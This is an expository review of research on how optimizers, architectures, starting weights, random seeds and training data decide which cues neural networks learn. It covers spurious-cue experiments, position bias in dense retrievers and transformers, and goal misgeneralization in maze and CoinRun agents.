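*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random (2025)* suggests how an optimizer could weaken an architecture's bias toward simple functions. Simple functions occupy more of the space of possible weights, which makes them easier to find. The Adam optimizer adapts each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients. This may partly undo this advantage, which could explain why Adam often generalizes worse than SGD. However, weakening the bias could improve generalization if the simplest function relies on a spurious cue.

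In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared two optimizers, SGD and Adam, on handwritten digits. Every 0 had a small red patch in the corner, and every 1 or 2 had a green one. The network had to separate the zeros from the other digits and could use either the patch or the digit itself. At test time, the researchers swapped the colours. Accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam, so changing the optimizer raised accuracy by 19.4 percentage points. They did not report how much this result varied across random seeds.

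They also trained a linear model, which can only add up weighted pixel values, and checked how often each network's predictions matched the linear model's. The SGD network's predictions matched on 95.5% of test images and the Adam network's on 84%, which suggests that the SGD network had learned the simpler function.

The difference comes from how far each optimizer moves each weight. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 for the weight on an easy feature and 0.1 for the weight on a harder one. SGD moves the first weight ten times as far as the second. Adam's first step moves both equally far, because it divides each slope by its own size. With Adam, the harder feature therefore has a better chance of influencing the network before the easy one has fitted the data.

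Vasudeva and colleagues proved a version of this for points in a plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary bends around the left-hand cluster. Gradient descent aligns every neuron with the horizontal axis, so the boundary is a straight vertical line and the prediction depends only on the horizontal coordinate. Under Adam without momentum (its memory of earlier gradients), some neurons point diagonally. In a very wide network, the prediction becomes the sign of 3x₁ + |x₂|, which uses both coordinates and makes fewer errors than the straight boundary under certain conditions on the clusters.

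The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss. In a simulation with 5,000 points and an ordinary loss, Adam was only 0.32 percentage points more accurate. A small difference in accuracy on the training distribution can therefore come with a much larger one when a cue reverses.

Adam does not remove the problem. In another experiment, each image combined a digit, which predicted the label 95% of the time, with a photograph of a car or truck, which always predicted it. On the worst of four groups of test images, accuracy averaged 0.81% with SGD and 14.17% with Adam. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, accuracy on the worst group rose to 71.04% and 84.66%. Even the SGD network had apparently learned a lot about the photographs, though its original answers did not reflect this.

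### Why "the optimizer" is too coarse a cause

Choosing a better optimizer does not always fix a spurious cue. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a task in which each example had 3,124 inputs, of which only 80 carried information about the label. For the hardest half of the examples, the label was the product of four hidden signs, and the simpler relations built into the task did not help predict it. The researchers tried 20 optimizer settings, and all of them scored between 49.86% and 50.53% on these examples, where guessing gives 50%.

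Zhang and Liu then froze the first-layer weights attached to the 3,044 irrelevant inputs at their random starting values. The data stayed the same, and the irrelevant inputs still reached the network. Without this test, a researcher might reasonably conclude that the learner was not the cause.

| Condition | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 50.24% | 50.40% | 49.86% |
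| Weights from irrelevant inputs frozen | 70.56% | 68.47% | 69.00% |
| Irrelevant inputs removed only after training | 50.11% | 50.20% | 50.48% |

Muon is a newer optimizer that adjusts whole weight matrices at once. Zhang and Liu tested freezing with only these three optimizers, using three seeds, and results improved with every seed. Removing the irrelevant inputs after training did not help, so the damage must have happened during training.

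Memorization is one possible explanation. With 8,192 training examples, an irrelevant input typically has a chance correlation of about 0.01 with the label. Thousands of these correlations together could let a network fit its training examples without learning the rule. The experiment does not establish that this happened. Freezing also left only 21,250 of the 800,514 weights trainable, but having fewer trainable weights can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy stayed near 50% when the researchers froze only the weights from the 2,724 inputs of pure background noise. Those made up about 90% of the weights frozen in the full freeze.

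The failure therefore depended on which weights the optimizer could change, and swapping optimizers did not test that. The same restriction can also remove a difference between optimizers. In another task, one kind of example made up only 10% of the data. Muon scored 67.6% on these examples and SGD with momentum scored 55.6%, but after the researchers froze the weights from background inputs, the scores were 84.4% and 84.9%.

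SGD sometimes learns complicated rules better than Adam. When the label was the product of ten signs and there were no spurious cues or irrelevant inputs, SGD with momentum scored 84.78% and Adam 78.14%. Anyone claiming that an optimizer is biased toward simple or complicated rules should therefore specify the task and which weights the optimizer could change.

### Architecture and grammar rules

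Small differences in architecture can change which rule a network learns. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, used a question-forming task like the one in Qin and colleagues' experiments. The training questions fitted both the correct rule and the wrong rule of moving the first auxiliary.

They compared three older designs that read a sentence one word at a time: the simple recurrent network (SRN), the GRU and the LSTM. They combined each with different kinds of attention, a mechanism that lets a network use information from earlier words. Location-based attention selects positions in the sentence without using the words there, while content-based attention takes those words into account. The table gives the median share of distinguishing questions that began with the correct auxiliary, over 100 seeds for each combination.

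| Design | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|
| SRN | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 5% | 1% |

Switching from location-based to content-based attention raised the SRN's score by 21 points and lowered the GRU's by 61. Two parts of a learner can therefore interact, just as data and learner can, so it would be misleading to say that either kind of attention favours the correct rule.

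McCoy and colleagues changed one detail to explain the gap between the GRU and the LSTM. A GRU keeps the values in its memory between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's memory has no limit. With location-based attention, adding a limit to the LSTM raised its score from 5% to 43%, and removing the GRU's limit lowered its score from 78% to 54%. Unlimited values may make it easier to count words, which helps a network find the first auxiliary. This is better evidence for a specific learner-driven cause than a comparison of two whole architectures, because changing the same detail had the expected effect in both.

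A preference on one task may not carry over to another. On a verb-agreement task, also similar to Qin and colleagues', every design that read words in sequence scored 5% or less on sentences that distinguish between the rules. Only a network built around each sentence's grammatical tree chose the correct rule on both tasks, scoring 99% on questions and 94% on verbs.

The tree network also received the correct tree for every sentence, so its advantage could have come from this extra information. When the researchers gave it trees that ignored the grammar, its score on questions fell to 5%. When they wrote the correct trees into the text as brackets for a sequential GRU, the GRU reached only 35%. The tree network's advantage therefore depended on both its tree-structured architecture and the correct trees.

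The architecture decided the outcome only because the original training data fit both rules. When McCoy and colleagues added questions that distinguished the rules, the sequential GRU and the tree network both chose the right first word 100% of the time. Both could also learn the wrong rule equally well if the examples supported it.

### Whether starting weights can override the architecture

All these networks started from random weights. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, asked whether architectures would still differ if each one started from weights suited to the task. They used meta-learning, in which a program practises on many small tasks and adjusts the starting weights so that a new task needs very little training. One training step changes the starting weights θ to

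θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ),

where L is the loss on a few examples of the new task, α contains a separate learning rate for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Meta-learning chooses θ and α so that θ′ does well on further examples of the same task.

The researchers meta-trained 430 models from four families: multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. In one task, a model saw five labelled objects and had to infer a concept such as "red and square". Depending on architecture and input format, models that started from random weights averaged 63.5% to 73.4% accuracy after 200 steps, while models that started from meta-learned weights averaged 82.3% to 85.8% after a single step.

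Larger differences remained when the models had to recognise handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets.

| Architecture | Random weights, 200 steps | Meta-learned weights, 1 step | Meta-learned on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

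With meta-learned weights, the transformer did better than a convolutional network that started from random weights. But when the practice tasks covered only ancient alphabets, the transformer lost 34 points and the convolutional network only 5. Starting weights can therefore make up for an unsuitable architecture on familiar kinds of task, but the architecture matters more as the new task becomes less familiar. All the models failed when the new tasks were far enough from the practice tasks, as when they had practised arithmetic with moduli from 1 to 20 (the modulus is the number at which counting returns to zero) and were tested on moduli from 21 to 40.

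Bencomo and colleagues measured accuracy, not which of two rules a model followed, and they adjusted the learning rates as well as the starting weights. Their results still matter for diagnosing misgeneralization because meta-learned weights contain information from the practice tasks, much as pretrained weights contain information from pretraining text. An architectural preference found in networks trained from random weights may therefore be weaker or absent after pretraining.

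### Why one run of each learner is not enough

Random starting weights and data order can affect results more than the change a researcher wants to study. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, the SRN with content-based attention had a median score of 64%, but scores ranged from 17% to 90% across random seeds. A researcher who trained it only once could have reported a strong preference for either rule.

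Language models are more stable in some respects. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in their starting weights and in how the program shuffled and grouped the training text. Average accuracy was mostly similar across seeds, but the individual answers were not. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

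κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as on a four-option question with evenly spread answers, this means that two models agreed on about 62.5% of questions.

Two of the ten runs at the largest size also had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Suppose one run in five goes wrong like this. If a researcher trains one model with each of two equally good learners, the chance that exactly one of the runs goes wrong is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. When that happens, the researcher would probably attribute the difference to the learners, even though the random seed caused it.

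Training each learner with more seeds reduces the risk of mistaking variation between seeds for an effect of the learner. If the wrong-cue rate has a standard deviation of s across seeds for both learners, and each learner is trained with n seeds, the difference between their average rates has a standard error of s√(2/n). With s = 20 points, the standard error is about 28 points for one seed per learner, 9 for ten and 3 for a hundred. A single run of each learner also gives no estimate of s, so the researcher can't tell how uncertain the comparison is.

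Matching the runs helps when seeds affect both learners in a similar way. Zhang and Liu gave each optimizer the same data, starting weights and data order within a seed. Freezing background weights reduced Muon's advantage by 12.2 to 13.0 points in all three seeds, which is more convincing than three unrelated runs would have been. Researchers can't match starting weights when two architectures have different sets of weights.

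### What else changes with the learner

A new learner may follow a spurious cue less often simply because it fits the training data less well and has learned less overall, which would not make it a better choice. Mingard and colleagues and Peleg and Hein therefore compared only networks that had fitted every training example. In one experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam at the lowest training loss that both had reached. These checks help, but two networks with no training errors can still be at different stages of training. For example, the SGD networks with oversized starting weights had no training errors, yet their training had effectively stopped too early.

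Training time can also change the result of comparing two learners. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* trained networks on composite images that paired a handwritten digit with a small photograph. With a standard activation function, the network relied entirely on the digit. An activation function tuned to favour photographs made it rely more on the photograph, but with enough further training it again relied mainly on the digit. Comparing the networks only at one early checkpoint would have exaggerated the lasting effect of the new function. Researchers can avoid this by testing both learners throughout training.

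When the learner changes, the best hyperparameters usually change too. In an earlier experiment by Zhang and Liu, SGD with momentum scored 96.86% and AdamW, a variant of Adam, only 44.73%. Both used a learning rate of 0.05, which is unusually high for AdamW, and the experiment used only one seed. Freezing the weights from noise inputs raised AdamW's score to 95.07% at the same learning rate. The original 52-point gap could reflect the optimizer, an unsuitable learning rate or the freedom to adjust those weights.

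Tuning each learner separately makes the comparison fairer, but then the learners differ in more than one way. It is best to also report results with identical settings, which show the effect of changing one part. The separately tuned results show what a developer would gain by switching learners.

Tuning can also introduce information missing from the training data. If researchers choose a learning rate by testing on examples where the intended rule and a spurious cue disagree, they favour models that follow the intended rule, and the comparison no longer tests what each learner would do with the original data alone. Zhang and Liu avoided this by keeping the spurious cue as reliable in the validation data as in the training data, and weakening it only in the final test.

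## Synthetic datasets crossed with different learners

Training every learner on every dataset fills in the table of B(D, L). The table is easiest to interpret when researchers generate the data themselves, because they then know every cue, choose how well each one predicts the answer and how easy it is to extract, and can build test inputs on which the cues conflict. In a collection of skin photographs, by contrast, surgical ink may be only one of several spurious cues, and nobody knows how reliable each one is.

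### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separated two properties of a cue that earlier work had often mixed together. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a learner can extract the cue from the input.

Their generator gives each example a label y, either −1 or +1, and two cues, a core cue z_c and a shortcut cue z_s. Each cue is a random number from a bell curve centred on yμ, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is a guess at the label. The predictivity ρ is the probability that this guess is right. Setting μ to 1.28 gives ρ = 0.9, and a smaller μ gives a less reliable cue. The generator then mixes the cues into an input of 100 numbers,

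x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions and α_s and α_c set the size of each cue. Multiplying α_s by ten makes the shortcut ten times larger in the input but no better at predicting the label. The researchers could also make a cue less available by passing it through several layers of a random network, which the learner would have to undo.

They tested each trained model on 900 combinations of the two cues, including many where the cues disagreed. An ideal classifier would also use the shortcut to some extent, so they counted only reliance beyond that as bias. When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks preferred it even when it was less predictive than the core cue. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear models were nearly unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer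 with a standard nonlinear activation function produced a clear bias. Data and learner therefore interact, because amplifying the shortcut changes cue reliance much more in nonlinear networks than in linear ones.

Hermann and colleagues derived that a very wide two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product αμ. If the core cue has a predictivity of 0.9 (μ = 1.28) and the shortcut 0.85 (μ = 1.04), the network is more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification in the input, α, is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times the core cue's. In a linear network, amplification makes no difference to this comparison. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the threshold is only a rough guide for real networks.

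Hermann and colleagues describe shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. That may be true of the general tendency, but which cue a network uses can also depend on the optimizer, even when the architecture and images are the same.

### Digits with a telltale pixel

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one bright pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit. Each digit had its own pixel location, so the digit's shape and the pixel each predicted the label perfectly. The researchers trained a small convolutional network with either SGD or Muon, then tested it on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel in a different digit's location. On the conflicting images, the network trained with SGD ended up following the shape more often than the pixel, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often.

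The explanation comes from a simpler network with two layers and no activation function. The network's task splits into independent components, each with a strength s that measures how strongly it links inputs to outputs. Under gradient descent from very small starting weights, the network learns each component at a rate that depends on the component's strength and how much of it the network has already learned. Learning time is proportional to 1/s, so a component with s = 4 takes a quarter as long as one with s = 1. The network has mostly learned the strong component before the weak one becomes noticeable.

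Muon removes this head start. The proposed update to a weight matrix can be written as G = USVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and S contains the size of the update along each direction. Muon approximately replaces G with UVᵀ, which makes these sizes equal. In a simplified version of Muon, the learned size of component k at time t is min(t², s_k), where s_k is the component's strength. With strengths of 4 and 1, both components grow at the same rate until t = 1, when they reach size 1 and the weak one is complete. The strong one is complete at t = 2.

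Whether this helps depends on which cue is stronger. When the pixel is faint, the digit is the stronger cue, and SGD learns it before the pixel has much influence. When the pixel is bright, SGD learns the pixel first, while Muon still learns something about the digit at the same time. Consistent with this account, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel at low pixel intensities, and Muon overtook it as the intensity increased.

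This is a measured interaction between data and learner. It holds whether researchers compare rates as differences or as ratios, because the ranking of the two optimizers reverses. Whether switching from SGD to Muon reduces reliance on the pixel depends on how bright the pixel is.

One weakness of comparing peak accuracies is that the researchers found the best moment in training by using digits without the pixel, which a developer whose images all contain the pixel could not do. The preference for the digit under SGD does not seem temporary, however, since accuracy on the conflicting images levelled off in a run ten times as long. Both networks had also learned both cues, because a simple classifier fitted to the last hidden layer could recover either the digit or the pixel perfectly. The optimizers therefore differed in which cue determined the output. The experiment used one small network,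 and Dragutinović and colleagues give no figures for variation between seeds, so the exact intensity at which Muon overtakes SGD is uncertain.

When the pixel was left out of 5% or 10% of the training images, all the optimizers reached almost perfect peak accuracy on digits without the pixel, which removed the difference between them on that test. The reversal remained on images with a misleading pixel. A modest change to the data can therefore hide a learner effect on one test but not on another.

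Differences in the data explain why other results on SGD and Muon look contradictory. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a label that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, alongside a spurious cue that predicts the label by itself. When the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the cue eventually suppresses the true rule under SGD, which resembles the bright-pixel case. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that features learned with Muon withstand corrupted inputs and transfer to new tasks better than those learned with Adam or SGD. Adam could also do worse than SGD in the pixel experiment, but Vasudeva and colleagues found that it did better on synthetic data with a simple spurious cue and a more complex intended one.

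Zhang and Liu found a similar change in ranking between two synthetic tasks. In the first, the label was the majority vote of 17 independent signs, and a stronger spurious cue agreed with it about 90% of the time in training. In the second, the label was the product of two signs, and the spurious cue agreed with it about 65% of the time. The table gives accuracy on test examples where the spurious cue pointed to the wrong label, averaged over three seeds.

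| Task | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 17 signs | 35.7% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Product of two signs | 81.7% | 72.3% | 83.4% |

Muon did worst on the first task and at least as well as the others on the second, where its lead over SGD is small enough to be noise. Training without the spurious cue raised overall accuracy on the majority task to about 80% with all three optimizers, so each could learn the true rule when the cue was absent. But the two tasks differ in the reliability of the cue, the form of the rule and the amount of irrelevant input, so the table can't show which of these changed the ranking. The pixel experiment is more informative because it varied only the intensity.

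### Search models that favour one part of a document

The same design works on larger, pretrained models. A dense retriever is a search model that turns the query and each document into a list of numbers, then ranks documents by how similar their lists are to the query's. Many retrievers find a document less reliably when the relevant passage comes late in it. This might be caused by the architecture or by the training data. News articles put key facts first, and most answers in a widely used training set are near the beginning.

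Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested the two explanations as follows.

1. They divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had a language model write questions that only one part could answer.
2. Three other models scored how well each part answered each question. The researchers kept a question only if all three preferred the intended part by a clear margin, which left 481,236 of about 2.9 million.
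3. They built four training sets of about 41,000 questions each, with the same mix of document lengths. The answers were always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or spread evenly over the three.
4. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each set, which made 32 runs. Four were encoders, in which every token can draw on the whole text, and four were decoders, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier ones.

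The bias followed the data in all eight models. On short passages, Qwen3-0.6B trained on answers at the beginning scored 0.672 when the evidence was in the first 100 characters and 0.407 when it came after the first 500. After training on answers at the end, the same model scored 0.415 and 0.702. (The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right document is nearer the top of the results.)

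Yu and colleagues summarize how much position matters with a sensitivity index, 1 − (lowest score)/(highest score), computed over the groups of positions. The index is 0 if a model does equally well in every group. The results on short passages form a complete crossed table.

| Pretrained model | Answers at beginning | In middle | At end | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
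| Longformer-base | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.088 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

Every model was least sensitive when trained on balanced data. Across three benchmarks, balanced training reduced sensitivity by 56% to 87% relative to the skewed set that made each model most sensitive. On short passages, the reduction was 39% to 76% even relative to the skewed set that made each model least sensitive, so the data still had a large effect on every learner in the table.

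Wikipedia articles usually begin with a summary, so a model might have learned to prefer summaries rather than early positions. To check, the researchers moved the same passage to the beginning, middle or end of its document. This changed ModernBERT-base's average score by up to 37.7 points out of 100 when the model was trained on answers at the beginning, and by 0.7 points when it was trained on balanced data. Physical position was the main cue, although the kind of content mattered somewhat for one of the Qwen3 models.

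In another test, the researchers moved a relevant passage to ten places in a document and measured the document's similarity to the query each time. For GPT-2-medium, similarity was highest with the passage in the last place, even after fine-tuning on answers at the beginning or in the middle. Its search rankings still followed the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour without completely removing the earlier bias from its representations.

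A standard benchmark could have hidden the bias. In FEVER, a collection of factual claims to check, most of the evidence is near the beginning of documents. Averaged over the eight models, training on answers at the beginning gave a score of 0.491 on FEVER and balanced training gave 0.357, so a developer who looked only at that score would choose the biased models.

### Why causal attention favours early tokens

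There is also a mathematical argument for blaming the architecture. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, studied the causal mask, the rule in decoders that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose that a text has three tokens and that each one divides its attention equally among those it can see. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its content from each token. But the second token has also drawn half of its content from the first. After two layers, the first token's share of the third is

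1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18,

or 61%, and after three layers it is 79%. Early tokens gain influence because later tokens pass their content on.

Wu and colleagues proved that this happens whatever the text means. In a network made only of causal attention layers, with bounded weights, the share of any token j after the first is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ, where t is the number of layers and C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. This bound shrinks towards zero as the network gets deeper, so the first token's share approaches 100%. Position encodings, which give a network information about where each token is, can counteract this. Some weaken attention to distant tokens, which shifts the balance back towards recent ones.

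Later work has revised the theorem but still predicts a position bias. Real transformers have residual connections, which carry each token's content forward past every attention layer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes them and finds that attention no longer has to collapse onto the first token. Tokens' predicted influence is often U-shaped, high at both ends of the text and low in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) finds the U shape in untrained decoders with random weights, so this bias can't have come from the data. The paper also finds that standard pretraining does not remove the U shape.

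Wu and colleagues also tested their theory with small attention-only networks trained from scratch. Each input listed eight items, each followed by its label, and ended with a query from the same class as one of the items. The network had to output that item's label. When the matching item was equally likely to be in any position, the trained networks did better on early items than on later ones, and this gap grew with more layers. Since the training data didn't favor early items, this is a learner effect.

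They then ran a crossed experiment, training networks with and without a causal mask, and with and without position encodings, on data that favoured particular positions. Networks with a position encoding learned to favour whichever position the data favoured. Networks with a causal mask but no encoding learned only a preference for the beginning, even when the matching item was always last in training. Changing the favoured position therefore affected some learners much more than others.

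### How both results can be right

Wu and colleagues asked which positions an architecture favours when the data do not favour any. Yu and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning data can override such a preference, and found that about 41,000 examples were usually enough. In the table of B(D, L), the depth experiment compares learners on one balanced dataset, while the retriever experiment compares datasets for each learner. A large difference between learners does not imply a small difference between datasets, or vice versa.

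Position is also a cue, like the pixel. If the answer is always at the end in training, position helps predict which document is relevant, and a learner that can detect position can use it. The architecture affects how available the cue is, and the data determine how predictive it is. Yu and colleagues confirmed this by fine-tuning BERT-base with its position encodings held at zero. With the encodings, the score fell by about 0.030 from one group of positions to the next after training on answers at the beginning, and rose by about 0.048 after training on answers at the end. Without them, the model could still retrieve documents, but both slopes were within 0.001 of zero, so the change of data that had reversed the bias now had almost no effect on its direction.

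TinyLlama-NoPE has a causal mask and no position encoding, yet its rankings favoured the end after training on answers at the end, which Wu and colleagues' small networks could not learn. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model can infer position from other sources, such as padding and the use of the last token to represent the whole document. TinyLlama is also far larger than those networks and was pretrained on a great deal of text. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters.

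### What a crossed design can miss

A crossed table describes only the datasets and learners in it. Each of Yu and colleagues' skewed training sets puts every answer in the same third of the document, which is probably more extreme than most real collections, and all eight of their learners could detect position in some way. Both choices make a large data effect more likely. With mildly skewed datasets and several models that lacked usable position information, differences between learners would have accounted for more of the results. Similarly, an experiment with only faint pixels would have made SGD look like the safer optimizer in general.

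Because filling every cell takes many training runs, researchers are also tempted to run each cell only once. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment for two of the eight models, with three new sets of training examples for each, and the pattern held. But they kept the training seed fixed, so the repetitions don't show how much the results vary with the seed alone.

Pretrained models are also hard to compare, because switching from one to another changes the architecture, size and pretraining text at once. GPT-2-medium is a decoder that represents a document by its last token, but these properties are not enough to explain its lasting preference for late evidence. BLOOM-560M and Qwen3-0.6B share both, and their similarity scores followed the fine-tuning data. Other possible causes include GPT-2's type of position encoding and its pretraining text. To separate these, researchers would have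 to pretrain the same architecture on differently arranged text, and different architectures on the same text. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by training from scratch, but only with very small networks.

Results from synthetic cues may also fail to carry over to natural ones. Hermann and colleagues checked this with Waterbirds, a dataset of composite photographs in which the background, land or water, partly predicts the kind of bird. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell by more than it would for an ideal classifier. They concluded that the background was more available than the bird. This argument alone is circular, because the only evidence for the background's greater availability is the reliance that availability is supposed to explain. But they also enlarged the birds, removed patches of background and took away the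 background's colour, and each change raised accuracy on the conflicting images. This is good evidence that availability matters in photographs too, although experimenters can't set it there as exactly as they can set α_s.

Predictivity and availability are also hard to vary independently in datasets that don't come from a generator. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimated a cue's availability mathematically from the trained model and found that the estimate rose when the cue became more correlated with the label. In Waterbirds, the large number of land birds acted as an additional shortcut. The method also could not detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another. An experiment that crosses learners with two known cues may therefore miss a third cue that affects the result.

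Studies that use the same natural dataset can choose different cues as the intended one. CelebA, for example, contains photographs of celebrities labelled with many attributes. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a face was labelled attractive and treated smiling as the other cue, whereas *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats gender as the intended cue and hair colour as the spurious one. A learner that does well on one of these pairs may do badly on the other. The learning-rate experiments cover synthetic, partly synthetic and natural datasets, which is a sensible way to check whether a learner effect depends on the artificial cues with which it was first found.

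## Game-playing agents that pursue the wrong goal

Games give researchers much the same control as synthetic datasets because a program generates the levels. But training an agent is slow, and the studies below mostly changed the levels and used a single learner.

Langosco and colleagues used games from Procgen, a suite built to test whether agents can handle unfamiliar levels. Each agent received the screen as a small colour image and chose its moves with a deep convolutional network. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes well-rewarded actions more likely while limiting how much each update changes the agent's behaviour.

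### Moving some of the coins

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying how many training levels had a randomly placed coin. They separately measured how often each agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and how often it missed the coin but reached the end on levels with randomly placed coins.

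Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000, was enough to produce the large data effect mentioned earlier. Agents missed even fewer coins as that share rose.

"Run right" only approximately describes the original agents' behavior. An agent that ignores coins will still touch some by accident, so the researchers measured how often this happened when the coin was invisible. Even the agents that had never seen a misplaced coin missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so the coin had some influence on them.

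The experiment does not explain why this learner preferred running right when both rules earned full reward. The blog post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) suggests that agents learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training, because more settings of the weights produce that goal. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. Either explanation would make the cause partly learner-driven, but testing either one requires a second learner.

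Langosco and colleagues came closest to comparing learners when they compared two parts of the same agent. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward to help judge those actions. On 950 images from CoinRun, the critic's predictions were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no significant difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. They concluded that the actor and critic have different inductive biases.

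The actor and critic trained on the same levels and shared most of their network, so the difference comes from the learner as defined here. But their tasks differed. The critic had to predict a reward that always arrived at the wall. The actor only had to choose the next move, which was usually to go right, and no training level continued past the wall. The result shows that training on one set of levels can produce two proxies, but it doesn't show what another network would have learned in the actor's place.

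In a third game, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys because keys give more frequent feedback than chests. They did not retrain it on levels with spare keys, so it is unknown how much different training data would change this behavior.

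### The maze with a growing goal region

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent kept going there even after the researchers moved the cheese. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a square region in that corner, varying the region's side from 1 to 16 cells. Agents trained with larger regions found more of the cheese in fully random mazes. This is another data effect, but it is more gradual than in CoinRun. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

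Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied these agents more closely, using one trained network for each region size from 1 to 15. The networks for sizes 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The network for size 5 reached the cheese in 71.4% of test mazes where the cheese lay outside that area and the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Some of this difference could be due to the random seed, because there was only one network per size.

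In 82.4% of mazes, a statistical model using three distances correctly predicted whether the size-5 network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was correct in 71.4%. The network was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the corner, a long walk from the fork, or far from the fork in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because only walking distance should matter to an efficient agent that sees the whole maze.

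Mini and colleagues also found eleven channels, or grids of internal values, that tracked the cheese's position. They replaced these values with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The agent's trips to the corner are therefore hard to explain as a simple failure to detect the cheese.

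### A yellow gem or a red line

In another maze experiment, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so location could not serve as a proxy. Langosco and colleagues then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. The training data fitted "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" equally well, so the result could be read as a sign that the learner prefers colour to shape.

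*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) identifies a problem with this test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the network receives it. Shrinking made lines disappear about 50% of the time and gems only about 20%. Suppose the two disappear independently, and an agent with no preference goes to the object it can see, picking at random when it sees both or neither. It would reach the gem about 65% of the time. Poor visibility could therefore explain some of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

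The researchers built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that stayed visible. One training run took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. They trained 100 agents with different random seeds to reach a yellow line and tested each on 1,000 new mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

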